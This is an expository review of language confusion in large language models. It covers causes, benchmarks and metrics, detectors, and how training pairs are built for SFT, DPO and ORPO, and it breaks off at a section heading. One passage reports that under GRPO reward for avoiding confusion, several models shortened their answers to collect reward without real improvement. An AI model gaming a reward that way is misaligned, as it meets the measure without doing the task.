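# Reducing language confusion by fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO compared on language adherence and accuracy

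## What language confusion is and why models are trained against it

Language confusion occurs when a large language model produces text in a language the user did not ask for. It can affect the whole answer, a single line or a single word. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) coined the term and introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which has 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. Researchers already knew the behaviour from narrower settings. They called it "off-target translation" in machine translation and "source-language hallucination" in models trained on English examples and then used in another language.

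Marchisio and colleagues give an example of each level. Asked in Japanese for a short text on rowing exercise, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote a long article in English (whole-response confusion). Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B answered a Chinese question about the everyday uses of oil with a point about cooking that began in Chinese and switched to German mid-sentence (line-level confusion). Command R, from the researchers' own company, Cohere, wrote a Korean lesson on digital citizenship with the English word "would" inside a Korean sentence (word-level confusion). The intruding language isn't always English, and *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a Korean answer by Llama 3.1 8B with Ukrainian words in it.

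All of these are cases of monolingual generation, where the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same language. In cross-lingual generation, the prompt asks for an answer in a different language, as when an English prompt ends with "Reply in Turkish". Failures at the three levels would then be an answer entirely in English, a Turkish answer with an English closing paragraph, and a Turkish answer with one stray English verb. The cross-lingual task is harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept every line in the target language (the one the user expects) in 98.9% of its monolingual responses and 92.4% of its cross-lingual ones.

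Bilingual speakers also mix languages, but they do it on purpose, which linguists call code-switching. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by defining confused text as text that is neither in the desired language nor in one that suits the context. A Japanese writer will normally use the English acronym "AI", and Choo and colleagues point out that English appears naturally in abbreviations, technical terms and section headings. A test that counts every English word as an error therefore overstates language confusion. When a prompt itself mixes languages, the user has not said which language the reply should be in. *OLA* (2026) treats a wrong guess in that case as a separate error, a misreading of context. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) covers only unintended changes of language, but looks for them separately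 in the final answer and in the reasoning that some models write out before it.

### How the wrong language gets in

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

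Two settings control the draw. The first is the temperature, T. A token with score z receives a probability proportional to e^(z/T), so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens and a high one spreads it out. The second is the threshold p of nucleus sampling. The software keeps only the nucleus, which is the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

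Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example with p = 0.75. The text so far is "the quick brown", and one of the five candidates for the next token is 狐狸, Chinese for "fox".

| Candidate | Score | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 66% | 42% | 33% |
| dog | 0.20 | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| cube | −0.10 | 12% | 18% | 22% |
| 狐狸 | −0.20 | 0 | 16% | 20% |
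| after | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the lowest of these temperatures, the Chinese word falls outside the nucleus, so the model cannot sample it. At T = 1, the model samples it about one time in six, even though three English words are more likely.

The first position at which a token of an unwanted language appears is the confusion point. Marchisio and colleagues had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts at 100 tokens each, which gave 1,500 positions. English appeared in five of the answers, at nine confusion points. They measured the entropy at every position, which is zero when one token holds all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. It averaged 1.228 at the confusion points and 0.356 elsewhere. The nucleus, the set of most likely tokens from which the model samples, held an average of 3.56 tokens at the confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere. Averaged over whole answers, however,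 entropy was about the same in those with English (0.353) as in those without (0.365). The confusion occurred at a few isolated positions where the model had several plausible next tokens, some of them English. Nine points from one model in one language are limited evidence, and they show only that high entropy and language confusion occur together.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) later tested cause and effect by changing a single token in each confused answer from Llama 3 8B. At the confusion point, they substituted the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model produced for the same prompt, then let the original model continue. The line-level pass rate (LPR), the share of responses with every line in the target language, rose from 36.5% to 68.9% on average over 15 languages.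 The multilingual version scored 96.8%, so replacing one token per confused answer closed a little over half of the gap.

Nie and colleagues also examined which tokens each layer of the network favoured just before the switch to the wrong language. English tokens dominated in the early and middle layers, whatever the target language was. When the model answered in the target language, tokens of that language overtook the English ones in the last few layers, but in confused answers they did not. Language confusion therefore seems to arise in two ways. In Command R's Chinese answers, sampling could pick an English word when several words had similar probabilities, while in Llama 3 8B an English word was often the most probable choice.

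### Instruction tuning in English can create the fault

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good responses. Marchisio and colleagues compared four models before and after this step, using monolingual prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | LPR of base model | LPR after instruction tuning |
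|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

The two Llama models nearly always wrote in the language of the prompt before Meta tuned them, but mostly answered in English afterwards. Cohere's models kept to the prompt's language more often after tuning. A base model can score high without answering well, and the base version of Command R often translated a prompt instead of responding to it. Still, the Llama models evidently could write in these languages, and tuning taught them to use English instead. Marchisio and colleagues attribute this to mostly English instruction data, and when they tuned Command R's base model on English alone, its monolingual confusion did get worse.

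### How common it is in 2026

Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models. In the same study, the next release, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 99.0% on monolingual prompts across all 15 languages, up from 46.0% for Llama 3, but only 81.4% on cross-lingual prompts.

In the large models of early 2026, language confusion occurs mostly in languages with little training data. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on long writing tasks in 141 languages, which they sorted into six classes by the amount of text and data available. In the best-supplied class, all five models wrote in the requested language practically every time. In the poorest class, of 14 languages, between 11% (Gemini) and 30% (Llama) of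 the texts were in another language. Some of that is measurement error. The language-identification software gave the exact expected label to only 90% of known samples from this class, so the 11% may be largely an artefact, but the 30% is probably not. The models seldom declined the shorter tasks in the same study, even though the prompts for stories and translations allowed them to, so users usually get no warning that a model can't write in the language they requested.

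Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT answers in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. They apply GPT-4o's failure rate on the benchmark, where it scores 96 to 98%, to two billion daily queries. The estimate is probably too high because it applies that rate to all traffic, including English questions with English answers, where GPT-4o made no line-level errors.

Small open models, which many companies run and adapt themselves, do worse. On the same long writing tasks, Llama 3.2 1B kept to the requested language in only 49% of texts in the poorest class, and Qwen 2.5 3B in 21%. Mixing languages in a prompt can also cause language confusion. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), one irrelevant Hindi sentence in an English factual question could make Llama 3.1 8B reply in Hindi. Exact-match scoring then marked the reply wrong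 even when the fact was right, so language confusion can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

A more capable model is not necessarily less confused. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on six models of at most four billion parameters and compared the results with the models' scores on seven other tasks. Language confusion was moderately related to task performance for some tasks and models and unrelated for others, and they conclude that it is a distinct problem. They also consider it more basic than task performance, because a reply the user cannot read does not answer the request.

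### Remedies without training

The simplest remedy is a lower temperature. With Command R on monolingual prompts, the share of otherwise correct responses without a stray English word rose from 86.5% at T = 1 to 97.2% at T = 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature did less to prevent whole lines in the wrong language on cross-lingual prompts, where the LPR rose only from 64.0% to 68.1%. Nearly a third of these responses still failed at T = 0 because the most probable token was in the wrong language, and a lower temperature can only remove errors caused by random sampling. Beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, reduced stray words a little further, but widening the search from one continuation to ten lowered the cross-lingual LPR from 74.1% to 68.4%.

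Examples in the prompt can have a much larger effect. Five worked question-and-answer pairs raised the cross-lingual LPR of Command R's base model from 1.1% to 95.0%. For the instruction-tuned Command R, a single example raised cross-lingual LPR from 68.1% to 82.9% but cut monolingual LPR from 98.6% to 68.3%. Command R also used the requested language more often when the request was a separate instruction, such as "Reply in French" (about 85% of the time), than when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean" (69%).

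Other methods intervene while the model is writing. Choo and colleagues describe a "language confusion gate" that suppresses tokens in the wrong language during decoding, and *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) makes tokens in the right language more likely. Nie and colleagues alter 100 neurons in the model's last layers. For most languages, this reduced confusion in Llama 3 8B about as much as multilingual tuning did.

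Developers still have reasons to want the correction in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whoever runs the model has to apply a sampling setting, a prompt template or a filter every time, and people who download an open model may use none of them. Low temperatures make text repetitive, and examples lengthen every prompt. Choo and colleagues add that gates and neuron edits are harder to deploy than a trained fix because they often need tailoring to each model or invasive changes to its workings. They are proposing their own training method, but their practical point is sound, since a retrained model runs in the same software as before.

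### Two ways to train against it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on prompts paired with good answers, in this case ones that stay in the target language. Each training step makes the tokens of the given answer more probable. Choo and colleagues note that SFT usually requires a large amount of high-quality data and can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had.

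Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, a chosen one in the target language and a rejected one that strays from it, and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs no copy and combines the comparison with SFT on the chosen response. Both methods compare whole responses, and Choo and colleagues object that this can also make the correct text around the error less likely, which is nearly all of the text when a rejected response has only one stray word.

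## Measuring language adherence and accuracy together

If preference training makes correct text less likely, a model could keep to the target language after training and still give worse answers. Researchers therefore need to measure both language adherence (how far the output stays in the target language) and accuracy. Scoring choices can shift either result by tens of points.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

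Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark has 2,600 monolingual and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts across 15 languages. Native speakers wrote some of the monolingual prompts, and the rest come from translated collections. GPT-4o's line-level pass rate on the cross-lingual prompts averaged 92.4%. It was about 97.5% on short instructions and on questions that people had put to ChatGPT, but 82.1% on complex prompts with a median length of 159 words, so the average depends on the mix of easier and harder prompts.

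The researchers removed prompts that call for a single word, a list, code or mathematics, because language detectors work badly on such output. The benchmark therefore lacks the kinds of questions that test reasoning or knowledge, so accuracy needs separate tests.

Its scores rest on three sets of responses. R is the set of all responses, E_L is the set with at least one line in the wrong language, and E_W is the set with at least one stray word. The line-level pass rate (LPR), the word-level pass rate (WPR) and the language confusion pass rate (LCPR) are then:

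LPR = |R \ E_L| / |R|

WPR = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

WPR excludes responses that failed at line level, so it can be misleading by itself. The base version of Command R had a cross-lingual WPR of 100% but an LPR of 1.1%. LCPR, the harmonic mean of the two rates, stays close to the lower one and is about 2% here.

The LCPR does not measure the share of responses that pass both tests. A model with an LPR of 70% and a WPR of 90% has an LCPR of 78.8%, but only 63% of its responses (0.70 × 0.90) pass both. WPR can fall when a model improves. If training turns English answers into Korean ones with an occasional English word, those answers now count towards WPR and fail it.

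### The same abbreviations for different quantities

In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to answer in Korean. They credit their WPR and LPR to Marchisio and colleagues but compute them differently, with WPR as the share of all tokens that are Korean and LPR as the share of sentences in which at least 90% of the tokens are Korean. Choo and colleagues also describe their WPR as consistent with earlier work, although they compute it as the share of all words that contain only characters of the target language. They add a response pass rate (RPR), the share of responses with no confused words.

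A share of all words or tokens is not comparable with the benchmark's WPR, and "target-language word share" is a better name for it. Suppose a model gives 100 Korean responses of 200 words each, in sentences of 20 words, and ten of the responses contain one lower-case English word each. Suppose also that each word is one token and each line is long enough for the detector to label correctly.

| Measure | Defined by | Score |
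|---|---|---|
| LPR | Marchisio and colleagues | 100% |
| WPR | Marchisio and colleagues | 90% |
| LCPR | Marchisio and colleagues | 94.7% |
| "WPR" (share of tokens) | Lee and colleagues | 99.95% |
| "LPR" (sentences at least 90% Korean) | Lee and colleagues | 100% |
| "WPR" (share of words), counting English as an error | Choo and colleagues | 99.95% |
| RPR, counting English as an error | Choo and colleagues | 90% |
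| RPR, ignoring English | Choo and colleagues | 100% |

The share of words in Korean is 19,990 out of 20,000, or 99.95%. A sentence with a foreign word is still 95% Korean (19 words out of 20), so it passes the 90% rule. A reader who saw only the 99.95% figure would think the problem was almost solved, although one response in ten contains a foreign word.

The RPR has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how much of the text is in the wrong language. If only one of the 100 responses were faulty, the strict RPR would be 99% whether that response had one English word or 200. The word share would be 99.995% in the first case and 99% in the second.

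The RPR also depends on response length. If every word has the same probability q of being stray, a response of n words has no stray words with probability (1 − q)^n. With q at 1 in 2,000, that probability is 90.5% for a 200-word response and 95.1% for a 100-word response. A model can therefore raise its RPR just by writing less. Marchisio and colleagues limit this effect by stopping every response at 100 tokens, but they note that models that finish early still have an advantage, and that models whose tokenizers cut text into smaller pieces may have one too.

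Chen and colleagues propose a graded measure called Language Confusion Entropy. They identify the language of each line or word and convert the counts into proportions. Each expected language with proportion p adds −(1 − p) log p to the score, and each unexpected one adds −p log p. With natural logarithms, the Korean example scores about 0.004 at word level, and output that is half Korean and half English scores 0.69. On the benchmark, the line-level version correlates closely with LPR (rank correlation −0.83), and the word-level version correlates less closely with WPR (−0.50). For cross-lingual prompts, they also count the prompt's language as expected. If an English prompt requests Turkish, output entirely in English therefore gets the same score as output entirely in Turkish.

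### How detectors work and where they err

To label whole lines, Marchisio and colleagues use fastText, a statistical classifier that covers 176 languages. As *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains, it represents a text by adding up learned vectors for its words and short character sequences. It then outputs the best-matching language. Short lines contain little evidence of their language, so Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText only to lines of more than four words. A three-word English heading in a Korean answer therefore passes the line-level test.

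Closely related languages cause errors in the other direction, where a correct answer can fail because its language resembles another. For *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected short sentences that are correct in two languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. When detectors had to choose one label per sentence, OpenLID labelled 91% of the shared Czech and Slovak sentences as Czech, while fastText labelled 62% of them as Slovak. Such errors may have affected the benchmark's results for Indonesian, which is very close to Malay. All eight models that averaged above 98% on monolingual prompts had their lowest score in Indonesian, between 92% and 97%.

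Tichý and Libovický also converted Russian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian text to Latin letters. FastText had identified the language of the original text almost perfectly, but it identified none of the converted text correctly. An answer in romanised Russian would therefore fail the line-level test even if the user had written in romanised Russian.

To detect single words in the wrong language, the benchmark uses two simpler rules. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese responses, it searches for words from an English dictionary, excluding capitalised entries, which are mostly names and acronyms. In responses in Latin-script languages, it searches only for non-Latin characters. Both rules produce few false alarms but miss many wrong-language words. For example, a Ukrainian word in a Korean answer passes because it is not English, and an English verb in a Turkish answer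 passes because its letters are Latin.

Choo and colleagues use the Unicode standard to identify the script of each character in an answer, and a word fails if any of its characters is foreign to the target language. Their detector exempts web addresses, units of measurement, function names and words that begin with a capital letter. They checked 10,937 flagged cases by hand and found nine false alarms, mostly rare emojis. They also estimate that the detector misses practically no errors, but that can be true only of errors that change the script. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so a Chinese word in a Japanese answer can pass.

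Neither a dictionary nor a script check can determine whether a foreign word belongs in a sentence. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026), a study of speech recognition, found that word-level language detection flagged errors even in the correct reference transcripts, partly because of loanwords such as "Kindergarten" and names such as "Versace". A character-level check flagged almost nothing in the same transcripts, but it would also accept output consisting only of the word "hello". *HiKE* (2025), a speech test for mixed Korean and English, accepts both "bus" and the Korean spelling 버스, which is pronounced almost like the English word.

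Asking a language model to judge each word has not solved this either. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025) tested how well models could find the loanwords in texts in ten languages. The best, a Gemini model, averaged an F1 score of 0.47. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged words that were loanwords) and recall (the share of loanwords that the model flagged). Newer models may do better.

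Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, used human translations as the standard instead. They decided against the Language Confusion Benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed languages and its detector sometimes raises false alarms. They took sentences with professional translations into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean, Thai and Chinese and kept those whose translation has no Latin letters. If a translator didn't need Latin letters, a model's use of them is probably a mistake. On this set, 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's translations and 5.07% of Qwen3 235B's contained Latin letters. The method needs a reference translation for every test item, and like any script check, it cannot distinguish Spanish from English.

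### Ignoring English or counting it as an error

Choo and colleagues score every model twice, once ignoring English words (English-neutral scoring) and once counting them as confusion (strict scoring). They favour English-neutral scoring for everyday use because some English is natural in other languages, and an English term may be the most precise one available. They also warn that suppressing all English can distort what a model knows and lower its accuracy.

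The argument for strict scoring is that English is the most common intruding language, yet neutral scoring counts a response entirely in English as free of confusion. Such responses are why Llama 3 scored so badly on the benchmark.

Before any training, the four small models in the study averaged an RPR of 96.7% under neutral scoring and 63.3% under strict scoring. The strict word shares help explain the gap.

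| Test, before training | RPR, neutral | RPR, strict | Word share, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, monolingual prompts | 96.1% | 83.5% | 99.7% |
| Benchmark, cross-lingual prompts | 93.7% | 43.9% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge questions in the target language | 98.2% | 43.7% | 58.3% |

On the monolingual prompts, about one response in six failed the strict test, but almost all the words were in the target language, so most failures must have come from isolated words, many of them perhaps legitimate. On the knowledge questions, about 42% of the words were outside the target language, far too many to be only loanwords and technical terms. The models must have written long passages in English, and neutral scoring did not count them.

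Neutral scoring is therefore reasonable for counting stray words if a separate test catches lines and whole responses in English. The benchmark already does both, since its line-level test fails English lines and its dictionary rule ignores capitalised terms such as "AI". Strict scores are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but 100% is not a sensible target.

### Scoring accuracy separately from language

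Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, distinguish two kinds of failure. In a "language consistency bottleneck", the model gives the right answer in the wrong language. In a "multilingual transfer bottleneck", it writes in the right language but fails a task it can solve in English. To tell them apart, the researchers score accuracy regardless of the answer's language. Separately, they use the detector LangDetect to compute the share of responses that are mainly in the target language.

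Accuracy and language adherence can move in opposite directions, so choosing a prompt by accuracy alone can mean choosing one that gets fewer responses in the target language. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, Qwen3 32B got 51.8% of the questions right when the whole prompt was in the target language, and 45.2% of its responses were in that language. When the instructions were in English and only the question was in the target language, its accuracy rose to 60.5%, but the share of its responses in the target language fell to 8.4%.

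To find how many responses are both right and in the target language, evaluators have to mark each response on both counts. The two averages alone only narrow the share to a range. With 60.5% of responses right and 8.4% in the target language, anywhere from zero to 8.4% could be both.

BLOOM 7.1B had the reverse problem. On a reading-comprehension test, it responded in the target language 98.3% of the time, but its answers scored 4.2 out of 100. A model like this may be able to do the task in English but not in the target language, or it may not be able to do it at all. Finding out which requires testing it in English.

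English tests are also necessary after training, because a model fine-tuned on Korean answers could lose some of its ability in English, Korean or both. Choo and colleagues tested instruction-following in both languages, and science, mathematics and general reasoning in English. They tested general knowledge with a translated version of MMLU. They also gave models maths problems in English and asked for solutions in the target language. They scored both language and accuracy on each response to these maths problems, the translated questions and the target-language instruction test. Lee and colleagues checked accuracy only on a Korean multiple-choice test. They left out harder reasoning tests because their models were small, so they could have missed a loss of reasoning ability.

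### Answer extraction and response length

An accuracy score also depends on the software that finds the final answer in a response. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. With a widely used scoring script, GPT-5 got 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. The script expected English number formats, but French uses a comma for decimals, and GPT-5 could write two thousand as "2.000". A script that handled French numbers raised the French score by about ten points, and correcting faulty questions and translations raised it another 8.4, to 98.4%. Gemma 3 27B went from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali, mainly because the old script could not read Bengali numerals.

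The scoring script can distort comparisons of accuracy before and after training. A model that has learned to keep to the target language may also write more numbers in the local style, and a script built for English would then record a false drop in accuracy. A script can also record a false gain. Peter and colleagues' original script searched for a set answer phrase in the target language and gave no credit if it was missing. With such a script, a model that already solved the problems correctly in English would appear to get better at mathematics when it had only changed language.

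Average response length is worth reporting alongside language adherence and accuracy, because a model can reduce language confusion just by writing less. Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They gave a reward of +1 for a response without language confusion and −1 for one with it. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B soon wrote much shorter responses, and Gemma 3 4B's shrank to about three-quarters of their original length. Only Qwen3 8B's responses kept their length. Shorter responses have fewer places for a word in the wrong language, so the other three models could earn more reward without getting better at choosing the language. Choo and colleagues therefore left GRPO out of their main comparison. Shortening can also hurt accuracy on problems that a model solves by writing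 out its steps.

### Sampling error

Test questions are a sample of all the questions someone could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n independent right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

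| Test | Questions | Typical score | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33% | 3.3 | ±6.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,209 | 80% | 1.2 | ±2.3 |
| Benchmark, cross-lingual, one language (RPR) | 299 | 94% | 1.4 | ±2.7 |
| MMLU in one target language | 14,042 | 55% | 0.4 | ±0.8 |

A fall of two points on GPQA-diamond is therefore well within chance, while the same fall on the translated MMLU is not.

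Choo and colleagues list Llama 3.1 8B without further training once for each of the four target languages, even on tests that are entirely in English. Its four GPQA-diamond scores are 26.3%, 28.3%, 25.3% and 25.3%. The model and the questions should be the same each time, so the three-point gap between the highest and lowest scores evidently comes only from randomness in the model's answers.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference question by question. The standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B), where r is the correlation between the models' scores. On GPQA-diamond, this standard error is 4.7 points if the scores are uncorrelated and 3.3 points if r is 0.5. Most questions will probably give the same result before and after light fine-tuning, which makes smaller changes detectable, but researchers can do this analysis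 only if they keep the result for every question.

Results on translations of the same question are correlated, since a problem that is hard in French is usually hard in Thai. On MGSM, Miller found that accounting for this correlation raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same applies to averages over several models and languages. For example, sixteen fine-tuned models that each answer GPQA-diamond produce 3,168 answers to only 198 questions.

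Comparing several training methods also raises the chance of finding a false difference, a problem that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses. The original model and its SFT, DPO and ORPO versions make six pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be about 26%.

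## Building the training examples and preference pairs

All three training methods need clean answers, written entirely in the target language, and DPO and ORPO also need language-confused ones to reject. Developers can take answers from existing collections, construct them or sample them from the model. The choice of source affects what the model learns about language and how much of its other knowledge it keeps.

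### Choosing the prompts

Choo and colleagues took their prompts from Bactrian-X, a multilingual collection of instructions and answers with 67,017 training examples per language. They removed every prompt that contained characters from outside the target language, because some prompts call for an answer in another language. If a Korean user asks for an English translation or a quotation from an English poem, the model should answer in English, and a preference pair that rejects the English answer would train it to disobey the user.

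| Target language | Prompts left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 65,907 | 1.7% |
| Chinese | 65,676 | 2.0% |
| Japanese | 65,296 | 2.6% |
| Korean | 62,679 | 6.5% |

This rule is easy to apply, but it wrongly keeps some prompts and wrongly discards others. It keeps a request to translate a Korean sentence into English if the user wrote all of it in Korean. Applied literally, it discards a harmless Korean question that contains the word "Wi-Fi". It also removes every cross-lingual prompt, such as an English request ending in "Reply in Korean", so the training set covers only monolingual generation, which is easier than cross-lingual generation.

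Prompts that mix languages need a label for the expected language, because users rarely name it. *OLA* found 335 mixed Korean and English conversations in a collection of real chats, and only 45 specified the output language. Native speakers mostly expected explanations and summaries in the language of the instruction, but edits and continuations in the language of the text. A Korean request to polish an English paragraph therefore needs an English answer.

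### Clean answers and filters

For SFT, Choo and colleagues used the answers that come with Bactrian-X. Lee and colleagues started from OIG, an English instruction collection with a Korean translation. They used the Korean version of each answer as the chosen response and the English version as the rejected one, then applied these filters:

- The chosen response must contain only Korean text.
- The ratio between the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses must be from 0.4 to 2.0.
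- No instruction may appear twice.

The final dataset has about 10,000 examples. The Korean-only rule keeps the model from learning stray non-Korean words from the chosen answers, but it also excludes answers with ordinary English terms such as "AI", so the model gets no examples of acceptable English.

The length rule catches translations that break off early or run on. It also limits how much the model can learn from differences in length instead of language. But an accurate translation can differ greatly in length from the original. One rejected response from the set begins, "Make sure you have enough supplies, such as snacks and water." That sentence has 61 characters and its Korean translation has 26, a ratio of 0.43. Lee and colleagues do not state whether they counted characters or tokens. If they counted characters, this correct translation only just passes.

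### What each kind of rejected response can teach

A Korean answer and its English version have the same content, so a preference pair made from them differs mainly in language. *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (2024) describes using similar pairs, in Hebrew and English, for about 10% of a model's DPO data. The prompts included both languages, and the chosen response was always in the same language as the prompt. Including both directions is important because a model that sees only Korean chosen responses could learn to answer everything in Korean.

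A model trained on these pairs may learn only which language to start in. Once the first words are Korean, the rest will probably be Korean too, so training can separate the two responses mainly by changing the probability of the first token. This would still help against whole-response confusion, because models that began in the wrong language almost never switched back in tests for *OLA*. But it wouldn't prevent errors that follow a correct start. When the expected language was Korean, the models nearly always chose it but still wrote sentences in an unrelated third language in 5.4% of cases on average.

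To imitate errors in the middle of a response, Lee and colleagues took Korean answers from another collection, KoAlpaca, and inserted machine-translated English or Chinese words at random positions. The two responses in each pair are then mostly identical, and usually both begin in Korean, so the model has to learn from the inserted words. But random positions are unlike the places where models go wrong. In a Korean answer about batteries that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the English word "polarity" has a Korean object particle attached and stands where a Korean noun would. A randomly inserted word usually breaks the grammar, so a model can learn to avoid it without learning anything about language choice. The model was also unlikely to write that word there, so training has little to correct.

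Translating a phrase within the sentence gives a more natural error. *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (2026) does this with a language model, though with the opposite aim of keeping mixed speech as the speaker said it. One rejected transcript is "It's so 无聊 and dull", with the Chinese for "boring" where the English word belongs.

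Choo and colleagues instead drew 16 responses to each prompt from the model they were going to train. They chose one response without language confusion as the preferred response and one with it as the rejected response. These pairs contain the model's own errors where they occur. But separately sampled responses also differ in wording, length and sometimes correctness, and the model may learn from any of these differences.

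Length is a particular risk, because long responses contain errors more often than short ones. Suppose half of a model's responses have 100 words and half have 200, and one word in 2,000 is in the wrong language. Confused responses then average 166 words and clean ones 149. Over thousands of pairs, the model could learn to write shorter responses. Pairing responses of nearly equal length would prevent this, but the length filter that Lee and colleagues used would not, because it accepts even a 100-word response paired with a 200-word one.

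Selecting by language alone also ignores whether an answer is right. *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 30 responses to each maths problem in five languages. With random pairing, only 9 to 14% of pairs had a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one, and DPO on these pairs changed the accuracy of three models on MGSM by between −1.2 and +0.4 points. The researchers then chose responses that agreed with the model's most common English answer, rejected ones that disagreed, and dropped problems where all the answers were the same. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose to between 79 and 92%, and accuracy rose by 3.3 to 6.3 points. For problems with checkable answers, developers could require the chosen response to be both correct and free of language confusion.

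In the same experiments, maths accuracy fell for all three models when the chosen responses were each model's own translations from English and the rejected ones were its original answers in the target language.

The language detector that labels sampled responses also affects which ones are chosen or rejected. When Choo and colleagues ignored English words, a response mostly in English could be chosen. They used the same detector to score the trained models, so any error it misses would go unnoticed in both training and testing.

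Lee and colleagues trained their models only on pairs whose rejected response was entirely in English, and Choo and colleagues used only sampled pairs. Neither study compared the three kinds of rejected response, so the weaknesses described here are mostly inferred from how the pairs differ.

### How many prompts yield a pair

A prompt can supply a sampled pair only if at least one of its responses is confused. If a share p of responses is confused and the n samples are independent, the probability of at least one confused response is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Ignoring English, Choo and colleagues found that 3.3% of responses in their tests were confused before training. With 16 samples per prompt, the probability is 1 − 0.967^16, or about 42%, so about 27,000 of 65,000 prompts would yield a rejected response.

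The real figure is probably lower because errors cluster. Suppose all of them came from a tenth of the prompts, and each response to those prompts had a 33% chance of being confused. The overall rate would still be 3.3%, but only about 10% of prompts would yield a rejected response.

Errors also cluster by language. The next table shows the formula applied to the rates that Choo and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B before training.

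| Target language | Confused responses | Prompts with at least one in 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.27% | 4% |
| Japanese | 0.40% | 6% |
| Arabic | 6.55% | 66% |
| Korean | 8.98% | 78% |

The four error rates average 4.05%. If every language had that rate, 48% of prompts would yield a rejected response, but with each language's own rate, the average is only 39%. Sampling more than a million responses in each language would produce about 2,800 pairs in Chinese and about 49,000 in Korean. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from test prompts, and the training prompts may be easier or harder.

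Drawing 64 samples instead of 16 would raise the yield at a 3.3% error rate from 42% to 88%, but would take four times the compute. The gain would be much smaller if most prompts never caused errors. A higher temperature would also produce more confused responses, but many would be errors that the model seldom makes at its usual setting. When English was counted as confusion, the four models' average error rate on the benchmark's monolingual prompts was 16.5%, which gives a yield of 94% with 16 samples.

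A badly confused model has the reverse problem of too few clean responses. Llama 3 70B Instruct passed the line-level test only 12.1% of the time in six languages, so about 13% of prompts would give no clean response in 16 tries. When the model did not answer in the right language, *OLA* told it explicitly which language to use and paired the resulting answer with the original prompt. This method produced 1,079 pairs from sampled responses.

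*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a similar method for a later Hebrew model. After reading a long web-search result in another language, the model tended to continue in that language. The developers added an instruction to answer in Hebrew or English when they sampled responses, then deleted it from the finished pairs so the model could learn to use those languages without being told. These pairs and a set about the model's identity made up only a few thousand of the 260,000 DPO examples. Most of the others came from a general preference collection, half in English and half in Hebrew.

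### The model's own responses or someone else's

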